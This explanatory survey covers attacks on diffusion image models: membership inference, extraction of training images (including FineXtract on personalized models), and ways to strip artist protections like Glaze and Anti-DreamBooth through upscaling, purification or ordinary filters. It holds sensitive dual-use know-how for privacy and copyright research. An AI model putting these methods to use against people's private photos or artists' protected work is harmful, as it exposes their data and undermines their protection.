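CLiD subtracts the denoiser's error with a picture's caption from its error without the caption. A caption narrows down the training images that the ideal denoiser averages over, so it should help most with the picture it accompanied in training. The subtraction also cancels some of the difference between easy and hard pictures. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must control the denoiser's inputs and train shadow models.

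### Testing a model through its finished pictures

Most image services don't let users query the denoiser. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only finished pictures and the ability to supply the starting noise. The target is a fine-tuned copy of a public model. The attacker runs the public original backward on the image, a procedure called inversion that some photo editors also use. The attacker then gives the resulting noise and the image's caption to the fine-tuned model and measures how closely its output matches the image.

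Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four small datasets, each time taking the images outside the training set from the same source as those in it. The table compares detection rates for their test, the same test with ordinary random noise, and SecMI, which needs access to the denoiser.

| Dataset | Training images | Inverted noise | Random noise | SecMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 14.0% | 6.5% | 12.9% |
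| Text-to-image-2M | 500 | 21.6% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| MS-COCO | 2,500 | 21.8% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| Flickr | 1,000 | 16.0% | 5.0% | 14.4% |

Detection depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the caption. When a captioning model supplied the text instead, the detection rates on the last three datasets fell to between 4.8 and 6.8 percent. Knowing the exact original model is less important. In one test, the rate was 20.2 percent when the inverted noise came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8.4 percent when it came from SDXL-Turbo, which has a very different design.

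Lian and colleagues attribute the leak to the noise schedule. At the last noising step, Stable Diffusion's mixture of image and noise still contains the original image with a coefficient of 0.068, so the model might learn to use this remainder during training. But inverted noise contains far more information about the image than the remainder, since inversion aims to find noise that regenerates the image. A fine-tuned model could reproduce its training images more faithfully from such noise simply because it has overfitted to them. Repeating the test on a model whose schedule ends in pure noise would show whether the remainder contributes to the leak.

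### Tests that recognize the source of a picture

All of these experiments used models that had trained many times on fairly few images. The models at the center of copyright lawsuits trained on hundreds of millions of images and saw each one only a few times. Zhu and colleagues also claimed success on two such models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, with detection rates of 24.2 and 25.7 percent. The training images came from the web-scraped LAION collection, and the outside images came from MS-COCO, a curated set of everyday scenes. They described the two image sets as similar.

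Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, checked whether such pairs of datasets are similar. Their benchmark, CopyMark, has five setups. Setups (a) and (b) copy earlier experiments, while (c), (d) and (e) use released models that, by their account, saw each image once, with outside images from the same or a similar source. In each setup, they fed the images to CLIP and looked for a flat boundary that separated training images from outside images by content alone. The table gives the share of images on the correct side of that boundary, where 50 percent is chance, and then the detection rates of three loss-based tests.

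| Setup | Model | Training / outside images | Passes | Sorted without the model | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Latent diffusion | CelebA-HQ / FFHQ | 500 | 94% | 7.3% | 2.3% | 49.9% |
| (b) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / MS-COCO | 1 | 85% | 28.9% | 31.2% | 21.2% |
| (c) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / LAION | 1 | 52% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| (d) | CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / MS-COCO | 1 | 58% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
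| (e) | Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru / HakuBooru | 1 | 56% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison between (b) and (c) is the most informative because the model and the source of the training images are the same and only the outside images differ. Replacing MS-COCO with other LAION images reduced all three tests to little better than guessing.

Liang and You also trained an ordinary image classifier to tell training images from outside images without using the generator. In setup (b), it flagged 90 percent of new training images and 12 percent of new outside ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same pair of sources, so their 24 percent isn't evidence that Stable Diffusion memorized individual images. Their test might still work with better-matched images, but CopyMark didn't include it.

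The gradient attack by Pang and colleagues did somewhat better. On the images used to train its classifier, it made no errors in any setup. On new images in setup (c), it flagged 70 percent of the training images and 27 percent of the outside images. The classifier that ignored the generator flagged 46 and 39 percent of them, respectively, so the gradients probably contain some information about membership. But the attack's false positive rate is too high for it to be of much use as evidence.

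The two sets in setup (e) differ more than Liang and You suggest. They describe the sets as random samples from one dataset, in which case a classifier without access to the model should flag both equally often. It flagged 42 percent of the training images and 31 percent of the outside ones. With 2,500 images in each set, chance can't explain a gap of 11 percentage points. The gradient attack flagged 57 percent of the training images and 42 percent of the outside ones, a gap of 15 points, so most of its apparent success may come from differences between the sets.

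CopyMark's other criticism, that earlier researchers trained their models for too long, doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because people do fine-tune on a few hundred pictures and go through them many times. Lian and colleagues also drew their outside images from the same source as their training images. Their results are good evidence that publishing a model fine-tuned on private photographs can reveal which photographs it was trained on.

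### What a positive result is worth

Even a test that beats guessing can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and 1 percent of the images someone might ask about were in the training set. Of 100,000 such images, 1,000 were in the training set, and the test flags 50 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 99,000. The probability that a flagged image was in the training set is therefore

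$$\frac{50}{50+990}\approx 4.8\%.$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an image was in the training set by the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 5 here. If the chance was even beforehand, a flag raises it to 83 percent. With the rates measured for SecMI in CopyMark's setup (c), a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

Even an extremely good test gives less reliable positive results when few of the images tested are members. The gradient attack on the small CIFAR-10 model found 99.7 percent of the training images at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If 1 percent of the images tested were members, about half of the images it flagged would be false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack found 82.9 percent of the training images, and about 89 percent of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate therefore matters more than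 the AUC to anyone who wants to claim that a particular image was in the training set.

Liang and You write that identifying a single copyrighted image would be enough to prove unauthorized use. That holds only if the test never gives a false positive. An artist who tests 1,000 pictures at a false positive rate of 1 percent should expect about ten flags even if the developer used none of them. Liang and You also point out that copyright law generally requires substantial similarity between the two works, which a yes-or-no answer about training can't show.

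### Pooling evidence over many pictures

An artist usually wants to know whether a developer used their portfolio, and a weak test can answer that much more reliably than it can tell whether the developer used one particular picture. A test that flags 5 percent of training pictures and 1 percent of other pictures would flag about ten of an artist's 1,000 pictures, give or take three, if the developer had used none of them. If it flags 50, chance is a very poor explanation. Dataset-level tests such as CDI pool evidence in this way.

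Using the scores themselves is more efficient than counting flags. Suppose that scores for training images and outside images both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the two curves lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the artist compares the average score of $n$ suspect pictures with that of $n$ pictures that the developer can't have used, the difference in standard errors is

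$$z=d\,\sqrt{n/2}.$$

In CopyMark's setup (c), PIA had an AUC of 0.535, which makes $d$ about 0.125. Reaching three standard errors would take about 1,150 images of each kind. In setup (e), its AUC was 0.505, and the same calculation gives about 55,000. With 2,500 images in each set, that AUC is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance, so the number needed could be much larger, or there might be no signal.

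Pooling makes the choice of comparison pictures even more important. An artist might use unpublished work for comparison, but it may contain more sketches or come from a different period. A difference of 0.125 standard deviations from such causes would produce the same result as training on the portfolio, and adding more pictures would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A good check is to run a classifier that ignores the generator, as Liang and You did. If it can tell the suspect pictures from the comparison pictures, the membership result is hard to interpret.

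### Defenses and what they cost

Differential privacy limits every membership test but usually reduces image quality, so developers have looked for other ways to protect training images.

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways a service could restrict what its users see and control, using models trained on faces. With 5,000 training faces, hiding half or three quarters of the intermediate images left the AUC at 1.00. Hiding the noise schedule, so that the attacker guessed the wrong one, reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.91 with 5,000 faces and from 0.96 to 0.65 with 20,000. Releasing only finished pictures reduced it more. Each restriction also limits ordinary users, who may want to choose the schedule or number of steps. Refusing user-supplied starting noise would block the inversion test but also disable editing methods that rely on inversion. The same restrictions obstruct artists who want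 to check whether a company used their work.

Developers can also change how they train the model. Lian and colleagues tried a defense that measures memorization during training and adjusts the training in response. On MS-COCO, it lowered SecMI's detection rate from 17.0 to 2.1 percent. The inverted-noise test still detected 18.0 percent of the training images, down from 22.9, so a developer who ran only SecMI would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images adds almost no overhead, and many fine-tuning programs do it by default, but on its own it lowered SecMI's rate by only 0.2 percentage points and the inverted-noise test's by 1.1.

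Training on more images, with fewer passes through each, did much more to protect against these tests in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in LiRA's results on CIFAR-10. A company with a web-scale collection can do this. Someone fine-tuning a model on 400 private photographs can't easily find more. They can make fewer passes, but stopping early may leave the model unable to reproduce the subject or style they wanted.

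## Training images recovered from released models

In an extraction attack, the attacker starts with at most a caption or part of an image and recovers the training image from the model. The result is easier to check than a membership score because anyone can compare the output with the original.

In one of the first audits, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues found that ordinary sampling from a diffusion model sometimes reproduces training images. But they mainly compared content and style, and images that are similar in those respects can range from near duplicates to new views of the same kind of scene. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues set a stricter standard and deliberately searched for copies.

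### Searching Stable Diffusion and Imagen for copies

Nasr and colleagues began with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its 160 million training images, which are public. Since duplicated images are the most likely to leak, they used CLIP vectors to find near duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They then generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all.

The next step needs no training data. An ordinary prompt gives different pictures with different random seeds, so if many seeds give nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. Nasr and colleagues searched the 500 pictures for groups of at least ten that all nearly matched one another. Plain gray backgrounds caused false matches, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and counted only the distance between the least similar pair of tiles.

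They then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images. For two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance was

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2},$$

and a distance of at most 0.15 counted as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

By this definition they recovered 94 training images. They also checked the thousand most suspicious pictures by eye and found 13 more near copies that missed the threshold. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Of the recovered images, 58 percent showed a recognizable person and 17 percent showed products for sale. About a third carried a copyright notice that restricted their use.

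The search recovered 94 images, or about 1 for every 3,700 captions tried. The model almost certainly memorized more than that, because the search covered only 0.2 percent of the training set, stopped at 500 attempts per caption and ignored partial copies. Ryan Webster later found at least 500 prompts that make early versions of Stable Diffusion reproduce all or part of a training image. However, the rate for a typical image is probably lower than 1 in 3,700, because Nasr and colleagues chose the images most likely to leak.

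Nasr and colleagues ran the same attack on Imagen, Google's pixel-space model, using the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and recovered 23 images. Imagen has no image encoder, so its memorization can't be a side effect of compressing images. They conclude that Imagen memorizes much more than Stable Diffusion, but they compare Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated captions with Stable Diffusion's top 350,000. If all 94 images recovered from Stable Diffusion came from its own top 1,000, its rate would be 9.4 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for Imagen.

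A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They tried to extract outliers, the training images least like their nearest neighbors. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 outliers tried. Imagen is the larger model, with 2 billion parameters compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and it trained for longer on fewer images.

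### Diffusion models compared with GANs

For a comparison with GANs, Nasr and colleagues used CIFAR-10. A fixed distance was useless here, because almost every match below 0.05 was a plain blue sky or a green landscape. They instead divided the distance from a generated image $\hat x$ to a training image $x$ by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images, $S$:

$$\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in S}\,\ell_2(\hat x,y)}$$

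A low value means $\hat x$ is unusually close to one particular training image. The table shows how many training images were recovered from about a million pictures per model.

| Model | Type | FID | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| Ho and colleagues' DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
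| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

All seven models were trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. The researchers ran the same test on the same number of generated images from each model, and excluded training images that had duplicates. Image quality doesn't explain the gap between diffusion models and GANs, since the best diffusion model leaked twice as many images as a GAN with the same FID. But the models differ in size and length of training, and the researchers tested only one trained model of each design.

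Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better generators memorize more. Among the GANs, the evidence for this comes entirely from StyleGAN-ADA. DiffBigGAN has the second-best FID but leaked fewer images than two GANs with FIDs above 11.

Whether an image leaks seems to depend heavily on the image itself. Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 different training images from about a million generated pictures. They recovered 361 from a StyleGAN. The two sets had 244 images in common, while chance would give about 10.

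Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the two released diffusion models in the table yielded only two or three different training images per 10,000 pictures, and Gu and colleagues used a stricter test.

### Duplicates, captions and partial knowledge

Developers can remove near duplicates before training. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and retrained, the number of recovered images fell from 1,280 to 986. The comparison is rough because the 1,280 images came from 16 models, each trained on half the dataset, while the researchers describe a single retrained model. They expect deduplication to help more with web-scale data, since most of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near duplicates. That is partly because they searched only among duplicated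 images.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a few words in a prompt usually cause the copying, and that these can be symbols or seemingly trivial words. In their examples, replacing the two most influential words stopped the model from reproducing the training image, while changing many of the others, even an artist's name, did not.

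Prompt blocklists are unreliable. Wen and colleagues mention that Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from imitating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still produce the image.

An attacker who has part of a picture can do better than one who has only a caption. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had a diffusion model fill in each one 5,000 times. They ranked the results by the model's loss divided by the loss of a model not trained on the image. The ten top-ranked reconstructions were much closer to the real picture when that picture had been in the training set. Someone with a cropped or censored photograph could try the same attack.

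### Personalized models

Training images are much easier to recover from a model fine-tuned on a handful of pictures. Many people upload such models to Hugging Face or Civitai, and anyone can download both the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the difference between the two models to extract the fine-tuning images.

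Their method, FineXtract, assumes that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution $p_\theta$ to the distribution $q$ of the private pictures:

$$p_{\theta'}(x)\propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta'$ is the fine-tuned model and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, grows with the length of fine-tuning. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives a relation between the three scores, which they rewrite in terms of noise predictions:

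$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta),\qquad w=1/\lambda$$

The attacker therefore amplifies the change that fine-tuning made to the prediction by a factor of $w$. If the public model predicts 0.2 for some value, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.3, and $w$ is 3, the sampler uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. When the attacker knows the training caption, the formula combines this amplification with classifier-free guidance.

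The attacker generates 50 pictures for every training image, sorts them by similarity into as many groups as there were training images, and keeps the most central picture of each group. The table shows the share of training images that FineXtract recovered from versions of Stable Diffusion. A strict match means a similarity above 0.7 on SSCD, the copy-detection measure, and a looser match means one above 0.6.

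| Training pictures | Fine-tuning method | Strict match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artists, 10 works each | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
| 20 artists, 10 works each | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Real models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Real models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

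The researchers summarize this as about 20 percent in most cases, which is accurate only for the looser match. The last two rows matter most to people who share models, though they cover only ten models with known training sets. LoRA leaks less, probably because it trains far fewer parameters.

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the training captions and the number of training images. Some uploaders publish their captions, and the researchers could partly reconstruct others from the changes fine-tuning made to the first trained layer.

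Researchers have suggested that artists could use extracted images as evidence that someone trained a model on their work. This evidence could be checked by comparing the extracted images with photographs of the same object that weren't in the training set. If those photographs matched nearly as often as the training images did, the model might have learned only what the object looks like.

Blanking out random patches of the training pictures reduced the looser match rate from 35 to 8 percent in a smaller test, and stronger distortions reduced it to 3 percent. But the fine-tuned models reproduced the distortions, which made most of the pictures they generated unusable.

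### Detecting and suppressing copies

A company that runs its own generator can watch for memorized prompts. Wen and colleagues reasoned that if a prompt leads to the same picture from any starting noise, its influence must be unusually strong. Classifier-free guidance already computes the noise prediction with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt, so they measured the average difference over $T$ steps:

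$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\|$$

The test used 500 prompts known to cause copying and 2,000 presumed harmless ones. After one generation step on one picture, which took 0.2 seconds, the method identified 76 percent of the memorized prompts with a false positive rate of 1 percent. After ten steps it identified 94 percent. Looking for near-identical results among 16 finished pictures, as in the original extraction attack but with SSCD as the measure, took 40 seconds and identified 52 percent. A false alarm does less harm here than in a membership test, since it leads only to a little extra computing or a slightly altered prompt.

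Once the service detects a memorized prompt, it can adjust the prompt's vectors to shrink the difference before generating the picture. This takes up to six extra seconds, and stronger suppression of copying makes the picture follow the prompt less closely. A developer can instead skip any image whose difference is too large during training. In one experiment, this lengthened fine-tuning from about nine hours to ten.

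*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that memorized pictures often come out visibly damaged under Stable Diffusion's original default sampler. Guidance multiplies the prompt's influence, so a memorized prompt causes abnormally large sampling steps. Because the default sampler reuses earlier predictions, it carries the resulting error forward. Other samplers can produce a clean-looking copy, but their steps are still abnormal.

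They ran 50 ordinary prompts to find the normal range of step sizes at each point in the process. When a step size for a new picture falls outside that range, the program scales the latent code or the step back toward normal. With this correction, no output from the known memorized prompts exceeded an SSCD similarity of 0.5 to the training image. The table gives the average time per picture for this and competing methods.

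| Method | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1.74 |
| Adding random words to the prompt | 1.75 |
| Correcting abnormal steps | 1.76 |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors | 2.47 |
| Reducing attention to the words that cause copying | 2.88 |
| Changing the strength of guidance over time | 3.43 |
| Optimizing the starting noise | 50.47 |

Adding random words to the prompt takes almost no time, but it reduced image quality. Adjusting the prompt's vectors often failed because the memorized image reappeared at later steps.

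The new method detects memorized prompts only slightly better than the older method of Wen and colleagues. With eight pictures per prompt and all steps, it identified 99.2 percent of them, compared with 98.8 percent for the older method. The small gap is unsurprising, because an abnormally large step mostly results from the difference that the older method measures. The new method's advantage is that the service can correct the picture without starting again.

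These results come from prompts already known to cause copying, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they don't show how many undiscovered cases a service would catch. Corrections made during sampling also don't protect released models, because an attacker who has the weights can run the model without the corrections.

### Whether the weights contain copies

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and an English court had to decide whether the model's weights are themselves an infringing copy. Justice Joanna Smith ruled on November 4, 2025, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

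The ruling covers only part of the dispute. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of a connection to the UK, and its claim about particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts. The main remaining copyright claim was about importing and distributing the finished model. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in the UK.

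Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge found evidence of Getty's works in the training data and treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation. But she dismissed this claim because, in the passage Wiggin (2025) quotes, "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". In her view, the weights are the product of patterns learned from the images.

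The ruling concerned Getty's works and the evidence at that trial, so it need not conflict with the extraction of near-perfect copies. Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't store most of its training images, because it has 890 million parameters for 160 million images, or about 11 bytes per image at two bytes per parameter. It could still hold enough information to reproduce a hundred or a few thousand images. Whether that amounts to containing a copy is a legal question that the experiments can't settle.

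Getty has appealed. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the company was expected to put its case to the Court of Appeal the week the article was published. In the United States, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The judge has postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

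### Copying an image and being influenced by it

A generated picture can owe something to a training image without copying it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether anyone can trace such influence to one image, person or artist. They compared a picture $y$ with the pictures $y_i$ that the model would have generated from the same noise if it had never trained on item $i$:

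$$\text{counterfactual radius}=\max_i\,\text{distance}(y,y_i)$$

If the radius is small, removing any one item hardly changes the picture, and they call the picture unattributable.

Retraining the model once per item would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford trained several networks on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they dropped every network that had trained on that artist's work. With four networks, for example, there are six possible pairs, so six artists can each be assigned a different pair. Dropping one artist's pair leaves two networks, and at least one of them has trained on each of the other artists. With 12 networks and six per artist, there are 924 combinations, enough for the 744 artists in one of their experiments.

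They trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The radius shrank as the dataset grew, whether they removed single images, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. They call this attribution decay. It also appeared when they removed the same share of the data each time, so the fact that each item is a smaller part of a larger dataset doesn't fully explain it.

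Averaging several networks might itself weaken the influence of any one image. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and again found a smaller radius with the larger set. This is good evidence for the effect, but only at a very small scale. They extrapolate from at most 162,770 images to as many as a billion when they conclude that such attribution is practically impossible for commercial models.

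Visual resemblance was a poor guide to which training images influenced an output. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose closest match in the training set was a painting by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the model generated almost the same landscape.

Larger groups of training images can still have a clear effect on what a model generates. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2023 data attribution paper, researchers removed the training images that seemed most important to a generated picture and retrained a CIFAR-10 model without them. The retrained model produced a noticeably different picture from the same seed. *GUDA* estimates the influence of a whole group, such as images in one artistic style, by briefly training the original model further, which takes less computation than retraining it from scratch.

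Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could help a developer argue that it had no access to a copyrighted work. That argument looks weak if the developer's records show that it downloaded the work. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if training counts as infringement, then "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

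A small counterfactual radius doesn't rule out copying either. Suppose a photograph occurs 100 times in the training set and the model reproduces it exactly. Removing one of the 100 files would change almost nothing, so the copy would count as unattributable. Heavily duplicated images are also the ones Nasr and colleagues extracted most often from Stable Diffusion. To trace such an output, an investigator would have to find all the duplicates and remove them together.

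## Re-tests of image protection and its use by artists

An artist has to protect a picture before posting it and can't change the protection on copies that other people have saved. Replacing the picture on the artist's own site may not help, because an internet archive may still have the old version. Someone who wants to imitate the artist can wait for better tools, try several and keep the best result. The Glaze Project, the University of Chicago team that develops Glaze and Nightshade, warns users that Glaze is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and that a future algorithm could expose art it protects today. A good test result therefore applies only to the removal methods tested.

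### Glaze's evaluation by artists

For the evaluation in *Glaze*, the developers surveyed 1,156 artists reached through professional networks, and 151 of them took a longer follow-up survey. At least ten participants rated each case, comparing four original works with four imitations and scoring the protection on a five-point scale. By these ratings, Glaze succeeded 93 percent of the time for historical painters, close to the 94 percent given earlier for working artists.

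Harder conditions lowered the success rate only a little. It stayed above 90 percent when the artist and the imitator used different image encoders, and above 85 percent when the imitator added noise to the pictures or compressed them. Protecting only a quarter of an artist's pictures still gave a rate of 87 percent, but with Anti-DreamBooth, protecting one photograph out of four was about as useful as protecting none. The measures differ, though, since artists judged whether the style was right, while Anti-DreamBooth's developers used a face detector.

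At the standard strength, 92 percent of the artists surveyed were willing to post the altered picture on their own website. About a third would accept four times that strength, at which the changes are easy to see.

Glaze's developers assumed that imitators would know exactly how it works, which is right for a public tool. But the developers also chose which countermeasures the imitators would try.

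### Imitations from protected art

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested their own countermeasures against image protection. They protected works by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at the strongest settings. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works per artist, either without further processing or after one of four treatments: added noise, diffusion purification, diffusion-based upscaling, or a more complex method that needs the model's weights.

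Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each imitation made from protected art with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. For each artist, five workers judged each of ten prompts, giving 50 judgments on style and 50 on quality. The success rate is the share of judgments that favored the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50 percent means the protection made no visible difference, and a rate near 0 percent means it spoiled nearly every imitation.

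Upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40 percent against each of the three tools. Its success rate averaged 43.5 percent for contemporary artists and 42.2 percent for historical ones. That comparison matters because Glaze's developers had criticized an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, for having little effect on artists whose work the base model didn't already know.

Glaze did worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard public fine-tuning script and no processing, workers preferred the imitation from protected art to the one from unprotected art 30 percent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implies at most 10 percent. An imitation from protected art should win only if it succeeds, which happened in 6 percent of cases in that evaluation, or if the imitation from unprotected art fails, which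 happened in 4 percent.

Mechanical Turk workers aren't artists, and some of them may click at random, which pushes any result toward 50 percent. If a share $r$ of them guesses, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$(1-r)\,p+\tfrac12 r .$$

Half the workers would have to guess to turn a true rate of 10 percent into 30 percent, and three quarters would have to guess to turn it into 40 percent. Hönig and colleagues screened out careless workers, so guessing is unlikely to explain the results. The workers' lack of expertise could explain more, since an artist may notice a wrong brushstroke that other people miss. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. The researchers argue that laypeople's opinions still matter because many of an artist's customers are laypeople.

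Hönig and colleagues also picked the best of the four methods for each picture, and these selections beat the imitations from unprotected art. The comparison favored the selections, because the researchers chose them using the workers' ratings and the model trained on unprotected art had only one attempt.

### The developers' answer

Hönig and colleagues warned the developers before publishing. In its reply, The Glaze Project confirmed that upscaling removed much of the protection from version 1 and some from version 2.0, released in April 2024 (CG Channel, *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*). The team objected that upscaling also damages the picture, especially faces, textures and high-contrast work. After testing the researchers' own code, it added that the code produced better pictures than the team's first attempt to reproduce the method. It also found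 that smooth, flat-colored styles such as anime are the most vulnerable.

The team then released Glaze 2.1, with changes intended to resist upscaling. *GLEAN* (2024) trained a removal model on pictures protected with version 2.1 and describes its results as promising. The current version, 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards, according to The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

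The two sides agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze Project compares its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to protect their pictures again as new versions appear. But a new version of Glaze can't protect copies that an imitator has already saved, whereas an updated virus scanner protects the same computer from then on.

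Hönig and colleagues worry that false confidence will lead artists to post work they would otherwise have held back. Glaze's own survey suggests this could happen. Among artists who post their work online, 53 percent had already removed some of it or posted less because of AI imitation, or expected to do so. If they keep posting because they trust Glaze, they gain publicity, but more of their work is exposed to imitation if the protection fails.

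### Purification and ordinary filters

Xue and Chen built a purifier based on their finding that pixel-space models resist most perturbations. The edits had an FID of 166 for unprotected images and 297 for images protected with AdvDM at a budget of 16/255. Purifying the protected images with the pixel-space model DeepFloyd IF lowered the FID to 161, so by this measure no protection remained. JPEG compression lowered it only to 296.

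A latent diffusion model also failed as a purifier, leaving the FID at 300. One likely reason is that its encoder has the weakness that the perturbation exploits. Latent models with different encoders can still be effective purifiers. For example, Hönig and colleagues reduced the protection by purifying with SDXL, which has a different autoencoder from the model they fine-tuned.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested whether such strong tools are necessary. They protected photographs with Anti-DreamBooth or one of three later methods that build on it, then processed them with either ordinary image filters, which involve no machine learning, or one of two diffusion purifiers. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results with DreamBooth. The table gives the share of generated portraits in which a detector found no face. That share was 13 percent when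 the model was fine-tuned on unprotected photographs.

| Protection | No processing | Ordinary filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| SimAC | 100% | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| DisDiff | 87% | 17% | 23% | 13% |
| HF-ADB | 13% | 10% | 17% | 26% |

These figures come from 30 pictures of one person, so the difference between 13 and 30 percent is only about five pictures. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people. Their conclusion that the protections fail completely is slightly too strong for Anti-DreamBooth. With a plainer prompt, the similarity of the generated faces to the real person was 0.69 without protection, 0.40 with it and 0.55 after ordinary filtering, so the filters removed only about half of the protection's effect.

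In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight protections on photographs of 50 people and 50 sets of artworks, each set by a single artist. They did not try to remove the protections, so their results describe the best case for the person using them. No method did best throughout. SimAC was strongest on most quality measures at a budget of 4/255, and MetaCloak was strongest on most at 16/255.

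The ranking also depended on the measure. All eight methods raised the FID of the generated faces, from 200 to between 329 and 381. But the faces scored as less distorted with three of the protections than with none on BRISQUE, an automatic measure of visible distortion. Glaze's developers and Hönig and colleagues both relied on human raters because they distrust automatic measures for judging style.

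### LightShed and general-purpose editors

Because protection tools are public, anyone can use them to produce examples for a program like LightShed to learn from. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, report that the program detected 99.98 percent of images protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. They also report success against Glaze.

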